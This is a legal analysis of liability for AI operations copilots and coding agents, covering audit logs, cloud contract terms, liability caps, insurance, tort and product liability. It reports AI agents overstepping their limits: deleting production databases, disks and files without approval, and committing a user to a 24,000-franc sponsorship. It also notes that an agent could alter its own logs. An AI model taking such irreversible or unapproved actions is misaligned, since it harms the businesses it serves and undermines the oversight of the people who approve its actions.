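- if nobody approved it, which mode or rule let it through and who set that mode or rule
- whose credentials the command used

The time taken is easy to overlook. If an approver accepts a three-page repair plan in two seconds, they didn't read it.

Azure SRE Agent records much of this. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, which cover every tool call with its inputs and output, the Azure commands the agent ran, and each decision to approve or reject. For each incident, the log records whether the agent was in review or autonomous mode and which response plan it followed. Microsoft says elsewhere that customers can see who approved an action, but it doesn't list the fields of the approval event, so a customer should make a test approval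 and check that the approver's name appears. The documented incident fields don't include who put the response plan in autonomous mode, which is the decision that matters most when nobody approved the change.

AWS's CloudTrail records who approved an action and what the action was. The agent also keeps a journal of its reasoning and steps, which AWS says the agent can't alter afterwards. The journal can show what the agent had read before it acted.

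If Azure SRE Agent runs a command with an administrator's borrowed access, the affected system's log may show the administrator's name as though they had typed the command. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a field that marks whether an agent identity started or performed an event, but this helps only when the agent acts under an identity that Entra recognises as an agent's. The customer should be able to match the administrator's log entry to the copilot's own record of the command.

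The log also has to be stored where the copilot can't change it. Azure SRE Agent stores its log in a monitoring resource in the customer's account, and even a Reader-level agent can change monitoring settings across the subscription. Some of those settings may affect its own log, so the customer should send a copy of the log to an account the agent can't access.

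## Who bears the loss under the contract, and does insurance pay?

The customer usually bears most of the loss. A good log can help establish who approved a deletion, but how much anyone pays depends first on the contract. The large cloud companies' standard terms leave customers responsible for what agents do in their accounts. If the retailer's contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees and excludes lost sales, the retailer can recover at most $60,000 of its $400,000 loss. Insurance may cover more, but the policy most likely to pay is one the retailer buys itself.

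### The cloud companies' standard terms

Of the three large cloud companies, Google Cloud has the most direct terms on agents. They make the customer "solely responsible" for an AI agent's actions, for authorising its access to data and systems, and for supervising it in production. The clause covers both Google's agents and those the customer builds, and has no exception for actions nobody asked for.

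AWS's terms have much the same effect, though they don't mention agents. The AWS Customer Agreement (2026) makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them. The exception is for activities caused by AWS's own breach, but AWS promises little that it could breach, because it supplies its services "as is". Customers must also secure their accounts and keep their own backups. A retailer could therefore have no claim against AWS for a deletion it never authorised.

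Even a customer with a valid claim would recover little. AWS excludes lost revenue, lost profits and the value of the customer's data, and caps the rest at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability. Suppose the retailer paid AWS $300,000 a year, including $6,000 for AWS's operations agent, and the agent made a ruinous configuration change. AWS would argue that the cap was $6,000.

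Liability caps for previews can be even lower. Under its Service Terms, AWS (2026) limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it, which is nothing if the preview is free. Google Cloud uses its normal cap or $25,000, whichever is less.

Microsoft's position is less clear. In August 2026, its Product Terms made the customer responsible for the design and use of "any application or AI agent it creates" with Microsoft's AI services. A customer creates an Azure SRE Agent in the sense of setting it up, but Microsoft designed most of its behaviour, so the customer could argue that it had only switched on a finished product. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four edits to this group of terms between May and November, so the parties to a dispute would first have to establish which version applied. For subscriptions, the Microsoft Customer Agreement caps liability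 at the amount paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident, according to the clause reproduced by Law Insider, a library of contract clauses.

The word "indemnified" in these contracts can mislead, because none of the indemnities described here would pay for a deleted disk. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss or legal claim. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that AWS added its operations agent to a list of "Indemnified Generative AI Services" on 20 August 2026, five days before customers could let the agent change resources. But AWS's indemnity for those services covers only claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. Microsoft limits its copyright commitment in a similar way. Google Cloud's indemnity covers "Generated Output", and the company states that this does not include an agent's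 actions.

Similar terms apply to work by human support staff. For its paid professional services, AWS makes the customer solely responsible for everything in production, including keeping AWS staff out of production systems. If AWS does the work badly, the customer's only remedy is a refund or a second attempt. ConductAtlas reports, in an automated summary, that AWS added terms for free technical advice in June 2026, which also make the customer solely responsible for testing and deploying whatever AWS supplies.

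### When the settings define what the customer agreed to

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI services for running them, goes further than the cloud companies. Under its *Terms of Service*, customers agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf" by Vercel's AI in accordance with their settings. This largely removes the difference between permission and authority. If the settings allow a deletion, Vercel can say the customer agreed to it in advance.

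Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) doesn't settle who decides whether an action was within scope. It includes that question, but the reply says only that customers are responsible for reviewing their settings. A customer could still argue that an action nobody wanted was not taken on its behalf, or that the agent bypassed the settings. But Vercel separately disclaims any loss from its AI's actions, in a sentence that doesn't mention settings.

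The terms also bind customers to the acts of outside tools they connect, for example by giving a coding agent an access key. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so a customer in that position could argue that it never gave the token to the agent. That argument might fail, because the October 2026 version of the terms, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes it, also disclaims responsibility for deletions that result from access by non-Vercel services.

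Coding-agent vendors use broad wording too. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, make the customer responsible for all uses that result directly or indirectly from the customer's access, even uses that break the agreement. The customer must also keep its passwords safe.

### How much can the retailer recover?

The retailer's contract is with its provider, and it may be more generous than a cloud company's terms. A support contract usually promises reasonable skill and care, and deleting a disk without asking would very likely breach that promise. The retailer's recovery is then:

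Recovery = min(C, D + L)

Here C is the cap, D is the $90,000 cost of restoring the data and the service, and L is the lost sales, which count as $310,000 if the contract allows them and zero if it excludes them. (A court would award lost profit, which is usually less than lost sales. The example treats the two as equal.)

| Liability cap | Lost sales excluded | Lost sales allowed |
|---|---|---|
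| One year's fees ($60,000) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Two years' fees ($120,000) | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Five years' fees ($300,000) | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| No cap | $90,000 | $400,000 |

If the contract still excludes lost sales, raising the cap above $90,000 doesn't increase what the retailer can recover. Removing the exclusion alone doesn't help either, because the retailer has already reached the $60,000 cap. To recover more than $90,000, it needs both a higher cap and the exclusion removed.

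Under English law, a clause that excludes only "indirect or consequential" loss often still allows a claim for lost profit, because that loss can be a direct result of the breach. A clause that expressly excludes lost revenue or lost profits, as AWS's does, is much harder to overcome. The provider may also argue that restoration cost $90,000 only because the retailer had neglected its backups, so the contract should specify who keeps them and how often someone tests them.

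The cap's cost to clients can be estimated. In the earlier example of a provider with 50 clients, the copilot caused an expected loss of $240,000 a year. If every contract has a $60,000 cap, the provider pays $60,000 of each $400,000 loss, and its expected share falls to $36,000 a year. The clients bear the other $204,000, which is $4,080 each, or 6.8% of the annual fee. A client could reasonably ask for a discount of about that size, or spend a similar amount on insurance.

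### Why managed service providers are exposed

A provider that agrees to better terms for its client rarely gets the same terms from its own suppliers. Suppose the retailer negotiates a liability cap of five years' fees and the right to claim lost sales, so the provider owes $300,000. The provider pays a software company $24,000 a year for the copilot, on terms like AWS's. It can recover at most $24,000 from that company, and perhaps nothing, since the company will argue that the contract excludes the retailer's lost sales. The provider must bear at least $276,000 itself, which is 4.6 years of the retailer's fees.

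Standard caps don't solve the problem, because each client has a separate cap. If one bad update causes serious losses at ten clients, the provider could owe $60,000 to each, or $600,000 in total. The software company's cap is a single total for the provider's whole contract, so the provider can recover at most $24,000. The $576,000 difference is 19% of the provider's annual revenue.

The software company may fare no better against the model developer. It would have to show that the developer broke a promise, and developers promise little about how a model will behave in someone else's product. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 also excluded lost profits and lost data, and limited liability to the previous 12 months' fees. That cap could be high enough to cover the loss, since the software company may pay the developer millions of dollars a year for all its customers' use.

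The provider normally has no contract with the model developer. This changes if it builds its own copilot on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, because AWS treats other companies' models there as third-party content with separate terms. Under the Anthropic terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the provider has duties to Anthropic, such as promptly reporting a compromised account.

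A provider that keeps clients' systems in its own cloud account takes on more risk. It becomes the customer under AWS's agreement and is responsible for all activity in the account. It must also indemnify AWS against third-party claims about its use of the services, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. If the retailer sued AWS over the deleted disk, the provider might have to pay for AWS's defence. Microsoft also requires an uncapped indemnity for uses in which a failure could injure someone or cause physical damage, which is a concern for a provider with a hospital client.

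A customer that claims damages from its reseller may lose the right to claim them from Google. Where a customer buys through a reseller but also has an agreement with Google, Google Cloud is generally not liable for damages "to the extent Customer has claimed damages from Reseller" for the same event. Because the wording is "claimed" rather than "received", a retailer that demanded $400,000 from its reseller and received $60,000 might have given up its claim against Google for the rest. It should take advice before sending the first demand.

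### Clauses that would help

The most useful clause limits what the copilot may do by itself. Autonoma, which sells agents for building and running software, defines four levels of autonomy in its contract. At the first level the agents only observe, and at the second they need the customer's explicit approval to act. A support contract could set levels like these for different kinds of action. The copilot might restart a test server on its own, but need approval to restart a live one and a second approval to delete data.

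The clause should name the people who can approve actions on the client's behalf. It should also state that by granting access, the client does not agree to every action the access allows. Without that sentence, the provider can argue, as Vercel does with settings, that the client accepted whatever the copilot's role permitted.

A logging clause gives the client the evidence it needs to make a claim. It should require the provider to keep the copilot's commands, prompts and approvals at least until the client's deadline to sue has passed, and to hand them over within a few days of a request. The provider needs the same right against its software supplier, which may hold the only full record.

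Notice mainly serves to reduce the loss. If the retailer learns of a deletion within the hour, it may be able to recover the disk before any grace period the host allows runs out. The contract could require Autonoma to report immediately any change outside the agreed limits, even one that seems harmless. Autonoma may be paid partly by the number of incidents it resolves, which would give it some reason to close a ticket without dwelling on the side effects.

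An indemnity helps most with claims from outsiders, such as shoppers whose orders disappeared. But a promise to cover every claim from a copilot's unauthorised actions is worth at most $60,000 if the general cap also applies to it. Businesses often agree a separate, higher cap for particular risks. The retailer could ask for a $500,000 cap for unauthorised changes and lost data, with lost sales expressly included. The provider should then seek matching terms from its supplier. A small provider is unlikely to persuade a cloud company to change its standard contract, so it may need to insure the difference instead.

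### When does a cap fail?

Under English law, a widely worded cap could easily cover the copilot's deletion, though the retailer might argue that the cap can't apply to something the contract never allowed. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument in *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980). A security guard on night patrol had deliberately lit a fire in the factory he was there to protect, and it burned down, at a cost of £615,000. Securicor was charging less than £9 a week. The court held that an exclusion clause can cover even a breach this serious if its wording is wide enough, and that Securicor's was.

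Gross negligence is a better way around a liability limit in many US states. In *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper, apparently believing the system was still switched off. New York's highest court held that a liability limit doesn't protect against gross negligence, which it described as reckless indifference to the rights of others. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The provider's conduct is what counts, since a copilot can't be reckless in law. One unexpected deletion probably wouldn't qualify, but it might if the copilot had already deleted two other clients' disks and the provider had left its permissions unchanged.

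Delta Air Lines is relying on this argument against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed Delta's computers in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike has said the contract limits its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed the gross negligence claim to go ahead, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. German law is stricter with providers, as standard terms there generally can't exclude liability for gross negligence even between businesses.

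US courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. They usually look for both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably one-sided result. Businesses seldom succeed with this argument, because courts expect them to read their contracts. A California farming company succeeded in *A & M Produce v FMC* (1982), a dispute over a tomato-sorting machine. The court refused to enforce the disclaimer and the exclusion of consequential losses in the seller's printed form. A retailer that clicked "I accept" on terms it couldn't negotiate can argue that the process was unfair, but it would still have to show that a cap found throughout the industry is unreasonable.

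Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in its own standard terms must show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a sum of money, the court considers what resources the business could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself.

*St Albans v ICL* is the leading example involving software. St Albans council bought a system from ICL to administer the poll tax, a local tax on each adult. An error made the system overcount the people who would pay, so the council set the tax too low and paid too much to the county council. St Albans lost about £1.3 million, including interest, but the contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance, the cap was small compared with the possible losses, and the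 council had faced a deadline with few other suppliers to choose from. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed that the cap failed but reduced the damages to about £685,000 because the council could recoup the rest from taxpayers.

The retailer's case shares some features with *St Albans*. Its loss is nearly seven times the cap, compared with about 13 times in *St Albans*. If the provider used its standard contract and had $2 million of insurance, a $60,000 cap would look low. But the provider is much smaller than ICL, and the retailer could probably have chosen a competitor or bought its own insurance.

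In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), Watford claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system, but the contract excluded indirect losses and capped the rest at the price paid, about £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the terms because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated them and could judge the risk for themselves. A retailer that had negotiated its support contract would be closer to Watford than to St Albans, so a court might hold it to similar terms.

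If the cap fails, the provider loses the cap's protection entirely, because the court doesn't replace it with a fairer one. A separate exclusion of lost sales might survive. The Act's test also doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, so the test may not help against a foreign cloud company. The next section covers claims outside the contract.

### Which insurance policies could pay?

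The provider's most relevant policy is technology errors and omissions cover, a form of professional liability insurance that pays legal costs and damages the provider owes clients for mistakes in its work. A copilot's mistaken deletion fits this description reasonably well. But the insurer pays only the damages the provider legally owes, so a valid $60,000 liability cap also limits the insurance payout to the retailer. The retailer can't recover more than that from the provider's $2 million policy unless the cap fails or the parties agree to a higher one.

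A provider that accepts a higher cap may not be insured for the added liability, because many of these policies exclude liability that a business took on by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. If it promises to indemnify its client for anything the copilot does, even when the provider isn't at fault, it may have promised more than its insurer will pay. It should show the clause to the insurer before signing.

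The retailer's own cyber policy can pay out without a finding that the provider was at fault. These policies often cover the cost of restoring data and the income lost in an outage. Some of this cover applies only to a "security failure" such as malware or unauthorised access. The retailer would struggle to argue that the copilot's access was unauthorised, because the retailer had granted it.

Many cyber policies also offer "system failure" cover, which typically applies to unplanned outages without an attack, but the definition may not clearly include a copilot's mistake. Some versions refer to mistakes by employees, and a copilot isn't an employee. Others require an unintentional outage, and an insurer might argue that the deletion of the disk was intentional. The better reading is that nobody intended the outage, but it would be safer for the retailer to have the insurer confirm in writing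 that the policy covers AI agents' mistakes.

Suppose the retailer has system failure cover with a ten-hour waiting period and a $25,000 deductible, and its checkout was down for 31 hours at a cost of $10,000 an hour. The insurer would pay for 21 of those hours, or $210,000, plus the $90,000 for restoration, less the deductible, for a total of $275,000. That is more than four times what the capped contract provides. If the policy limited cover for lost income from system failures to $100,000, the total would fall to $165,000. The insurer could then pursue the provider in the retailer's name, but the contract's cap would still apply.

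General liability insurance, which most businesses have, would probably pay nothing. It covers injury to people and damage to tangible property, and the standard US form specifies that electronic data is not tangible property. The insurance could apply if the copilot's action had physical effects. For example, if the copilot disabled the software that controls a warehouse's freezers, the spoiled food would be property damage.

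### AI exclusions and AI insurance

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One form, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes only the cover for harms such as defamation and some advertising claims. A third, CG 35 08, applies to separate policies for products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, so a copilot built on a language model would qualify.

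The forms are optional, so a business has to check whether its insurer has added one. They would make little difference to the retailer, whose lost data was already outside general liability cover. In the freezer case, CG 40 47 could exclude a loss that would otherwise be covered.

In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that is a greater threat to providers. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, and was written for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. A provider with that wording in its main policy might have no cover for a deletion by its copilot, even if a technician had approved it. The insurer could also dispute a claim over an ordinary human mistake that began with the copilot's advice.

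Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that fall short of an agreed level of performance. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from underperforming AI tools. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

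Insurance based on average performance may not cover the kind of loss the retailer suffered. If a policy pays only when a copilot oversteps in more than two cases per 1,000, it would pay nothing for a copilot that oversteps in one per 1,000, even if one of those cases costs $400,000. A provider needs a policy that pays for a single harmful action. The provider should also check that the policy covers clients' lost income and that the limit is high enough for several clients to claim after the same bad update.

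As more insurers exclude AI risks, low caps could also become easier to defend in the UK. ICL's ample insurance counted against it, so a provider that could show that it couldn't insure its copilot at a reasonable price would have a stronger case for limiting its liability. The customer would then face a lower cap that was harder to challenge, and a provider with no insurance for the copilot, so it should ask to see the provider's AI exclusions before it signs.

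## Can the injured party claim outside the contract?

A business can claim outside its contract, but it will usually struggle to get compensation for lost data or sales that way. The claim would be in tort, the area of law that compensates people for wrongs such as careless damage, with or without a contract. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a claim for data or systems that an AI agent damaged during an ordinary task, so lawyers have to argue from older cases.

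The retailer would rarely gain by suing its own provider in tort, because most liability caps cover negligence as well as breach of contract. Tort is more useful against firms the retailer has no contract with, such as the software company that built the copilot or the model developer, because they generally can't hold the retailer to a cap it never agreed to.

### Who was careless?

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates. In the retailer's case, carelessness is probably the easiest part. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a test for it in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

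B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose the copilot wants to delete something in 2% of the provider's 12,000 cases a year, and a technician paid $120 an hour spends five minutes checking each deletion. The checks cost $2,400 a year. The provider's out-of-scope actions caused an expected loss of $240,000 a year in the earlier example, so the checks are worthwhile if they prevent just 1% of it. English courts don't use the formula, but they weigh much the same things.

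The harm must also have been foreseeable, but a claimant generally needs to show this only for the kind of harm, not the exact chain of commands. A software company's argument that nobody expected an agent to delete a live database would be much weaker now than in 2024, because of the Replit and PocketOS deletions. Nolan (2025), *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, covered the Replit deletion for Fortune, and the PocketOS deletion followed nine months later. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described a similar loss from a production server. Model developers also publish their own test results for destructive actions.

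Duty is harder to establish against the model developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in its July statement that developers and those who deploy an AI system are "highly likely" to be liable when it causes harm while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports a more lenient view, that companies that make general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough.

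The two views are compatible. A company that builds a copilot to repair live systems has chosen that use and can test for it, while a model developer supplies thousands of businesses with different uses. Still, a developer that sells its own coding agent can hardly claim that it didn't foresee commands being run on live systems. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

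### Can a defendant blame the AI?

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A 2025 bill, AB 316, added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its wording covers the model developer, the provider and a customer that runs its own copilot.

The section does not create a new claim. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was also at fault. The provider could therefore argue that the retailer was also at fault for its poor backups, but not that the copilot acted independently. The second argument would probably have failed anyway, because the law treats software as a tool, but the section may save claimants the time and expense of answering it.

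### Several causes and shared fault

Fault by several parties does not usually stop a claimant from proving causation. The ordinary test is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. In the well-documented deletions, more care by any one of several parties would often have prevented the loss. For example, the PocketOS database would have survived if the token had carried narrower permissions, if the API had delayed the deletion or if the agent had asked first. Each of these failures can be a legal cause if it was careless.

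Causation is harder to prove when nobody can separate the causes, for example when a vague system instruction and a model's tendency to overstep both played a part. English law sometimes accepts proof that each party's breach "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya notes that, according to the final UK statement, there is no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

If the retailer's engineer approved the deletion, the software company would argue that the approval broke the chain of causation. The strength of this argument, like the engineer's own accountability, depends largely on what the approval prompt showed.

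The customer's own carelessness usually reduces its damages. The UK statement's examples include failing to follow warnings and failing to intervene when errors first appear. California's basic negligence rule also accounts for harm that people bring on themselves through lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316. If a court found the retailer 25% responsible because it had never tested its backups, $400,000 in damages would fall to $300,000.

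The evidence on PocketOS is mixed. According to Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database*, Crane says the agent was "configured with explicit safety rules", which would help PocketOS. But Railway had warned customers about its backups, so a court might well reduce the damages.

### The rule against purely financial loss

The biggest obstacle for a business is that negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. Courts worry that one careless act could cost thousands of people money and leave the defendant with unlimited liability.

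In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to stop work for 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 of profit it would have made on four more batches, because the power cut had prevented that work without damaging anything.

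Suppose the retailer's copilot had restarted the checkout during a sale and the retailer had lost $50,000 in orders. That loss would be purely financial because nothing was damaged. If a court treats the data on the deleted disk as the retailer's property, however, the retailer could claim the $90,000 restoration cost and the profit it lost because of the damage.

The main exception applies when the defendant has taken on responsibility for protecting the claimant from that kind of loss. In England, the provider may well have done so for its client, but then the contract and its cap also apply. The model developer probably hasn't, since it is unlikely to have heard of the retailer. California is also strict. In *Sheen v Wells Fargo* (2022), its Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's claim that his bank had negligently handled his requests to change his loans, because the loss was purely financial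 and arose from the parties' contract.

### Is lost data damaged property?

The best argument for treating data deletion as property damage is that it physically changes the device that stores the data. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a hacker had damaged disks by altering the magnetic particles on them. In 1995, a German appeal court in Karlsruhe also treated the deletion of data as damage to the storage medium.

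Two other decisions, however, make it harder to call data tangible property, though neither involved a negligence claim. In *Ward General v Employers Fire* (2003), a California company lost its database through an operator's error, and the court held that this was not a "direct physical loss" under the company's insurance policy. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a database is not something a business can physically possess.

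Cloud storage weakens the retailer's argument further. The retailer's disk was virtual, and the host owned the hardware, which presumably worked perfectly after the deletion. In *The Aliakmon* (1986), the House of Lords held that a claimant in negligence must have owned or possessed the goods when they were damaged. A retailer that kept the same data on its own server would have a better claim for the same loss.

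In New York, the injured party might also sue for conversion (wrongly taking control of someone else's property). The state's highest court allowed such a claim over electronic records in *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007). But conversion requires an intentional act of control. A provider that had never heard of the disk would argue that it did not intend to take control of it, and the copilot has no intent in law.

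### When the loss comes from advice

A claimant can more easily recover financial loss if it relied on a careless statement. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), mentioned earlier, Jake Moffatt relied on a chatbot's wrong advice that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

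A provider could face a similar claim if its copilot told the retailer that a backup was complete, and the retailer then wiped the original. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may be responsible if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. The UK group thinks a court should then look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment, because the chatbot itself can't be careless. Someone who only passes on text labelled as AI output probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

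Oddly, a copilot that gives bad advice could therefore expose its provider to a larger tort claim than one that makes the same mistake by acting on the system itself, because tort law has an established exception for financial loss caused by careless statements. The provider can reduce this risk with clear warnings, though a warning on every answer would soon lose its effect.

### Vicarious liability needs a person

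An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer wasn't careless. The claimant has to identify the person who committed the wrong and show that this person was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely connected to the job. A copilot isn't a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does.

The provider can still be vicariously liable for its staff. The retailer's claim would be strongest if a technician approved the deletion without reading the prompt. If the copilot deleted the disk in autonomous mode at 3 a.m., there might be no such technician. The retailer would then need to show that an earlier decision was careless, such as giving the copilot permission to delete storage or leaving it in autonomous mode.

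Some duties are "non-delegable", which means the party that owes them remains responsible even if it carefully chose someone else to do the work. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If a copilot took down a hospital's medication system and a patient was harmed, the hospital would probably be liable even if it had used the copilot carefully. An ordinary IT provider is unlikely to owe its business clients such a strict duty.

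Courts have also considered whether a software vendor can be its customers' agent. In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the company, rather than its software, was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it.

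The decision depended on US employment laws that make employers' agents directly liable for discrimination. No similar law covers technical support, so the retailer could use the case only as an analogy, to argue that a company that takes over part of a business's work should be liable for how its software does that work. The court also didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### Adapting the rules for employees and contractors

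*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers a detailed way to adapt older tort rules to AI agents and distinguishes three kinds of interaction. If a person controls every step, the system is a tool, and ordinary product rules apply. In collaborative planning, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the method, or the agent gives advice that a person follows. In "autonomous drift", the agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody agreed to.

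In one case Yao analyses, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

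To classify a harmful act, Yao would have a court answer four questions from the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, messages, tool calls, approvals and changes. The same questions work for the retailer's disk:

| Question | Davos agent | Retailer's copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, to speak or hold meetings at Davos | Yes, to fix the checkout |
| Do the logged steps connect the goal to the harmful act? | Yes, if the log shows sponsorship as a way in | Yes, deletion was a way to free storage |
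| Was the act within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions? | The log and settings would have to show this | Yes |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it agreed to a large payment | Yes, it permanently deleted data |

In both cases the agent pursued the person's goal by a method the person hadn't approved, so Yao classifies them as collaborative planning. Yao then borrows the rule that a client who specifies a result but leaves the method to an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Heyneman had asked for access to Davos but had not chosen the sponsorship, so Yao would consider holding the developer, the tool provider or the deployer responsible if the agent had no spending limit and no confirmation step for such commitments. Heyneman would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket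 authority to sign contracts.

For autonomous drift, Yao uses the rule that an employer isn't liable for an employee who has gone off on a "frolic". The user's liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for a defective design. This avoids leaving the victim with a claim against software that owns nothing. But it changes the law, because existing rules let the victim sue the contractor or the employee on a frolic, and Yao replaces that person with the developer, which wasn't present. Good policy reasons support the change, but courts would have to adopt it, and Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested against their decisions.

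The idea is most useful for interpreting evidence. Yao would have courts examine the harmful step rather than classify the incident as a whole. A copilot might reasonably diagnose a fault, follow a sensible plan for an hour and then delete something without the required permission. If the company that controlled the log failed to keep it, a court could assume that the missing record would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to disprove the claim.

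Yao also says that a customer who knowingly chooses autonomous mode after a specific warning may bear more of the fault, but has not accepted every action the agent might take. On this approach, a customer whose Azure response plan was in autonomous mode only by default would have accepted very little of what the agent might do.

Even so, the framework mainly determines how to divide responsibility among the parties. It doesn't make purely financial loss recoverable under negligence law.

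### Product liability in Europe

Product liability lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it covers none of the incidents described earlier. A major update after that date may bring an older copilot under the directive.

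A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, for example if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The maker of a component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the model inside a copilot. A business that develops a product for its own use can be liable too. None of them can exclude this liability by contract.

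These are generous rules, but most customers of support copilots can't use them. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data are not used for professional purposes, and its recitals exclude even data used partly for professional purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a loss that would fail this test. The professor is a natural person, but a syllabus and a year of lecture notes are professional data.

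| Loss caused by a defective copilot | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A company's order database | No |
| A self-employed plumber's customer list | No |
| A family's private photos, deleted from a storage service | Yes, if the loss has a cost |
| A computer used for both work and family life, physically damaged | Yes |
| Sales that a shop lost while its website was down | No |

The condition on the photos matters because, under the recitals, a person who can restore the data free of charge may have suffered no material loss. A family that paid €300 to recover its photos could claim that amount. Whether it could also claim for distress depends on national law.

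The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, meant to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but has scrapped it, according to Ashurst's *AI*. A European company with a damaged database therefore has to rely on its contract or national tort law.

The UK has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, injury and damage to private property, and pure software probably isn't a product under the Act. According to Whittaker, the Law Commission plans to review the Act, including its treatment of software.

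### Product liability in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law. A claimant typically alleges that a product had a dangerous design or lacked an adequate warning. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, alongside negligence.

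The retailer would have a good argument that the copilot's design was defective. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. A confirmation step before deletions would cost little to build and would barely change what the copilot can do.

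The type of loss is again the problem. In *East River v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a business can't claim in tort when a defective product damages only itself, and most states follow a similar rule. The retailer would have to show that the copilot damaged other property, so it would again need a court to treat data as property. Some states also limit strict liability between businesses with similar bargaining power.

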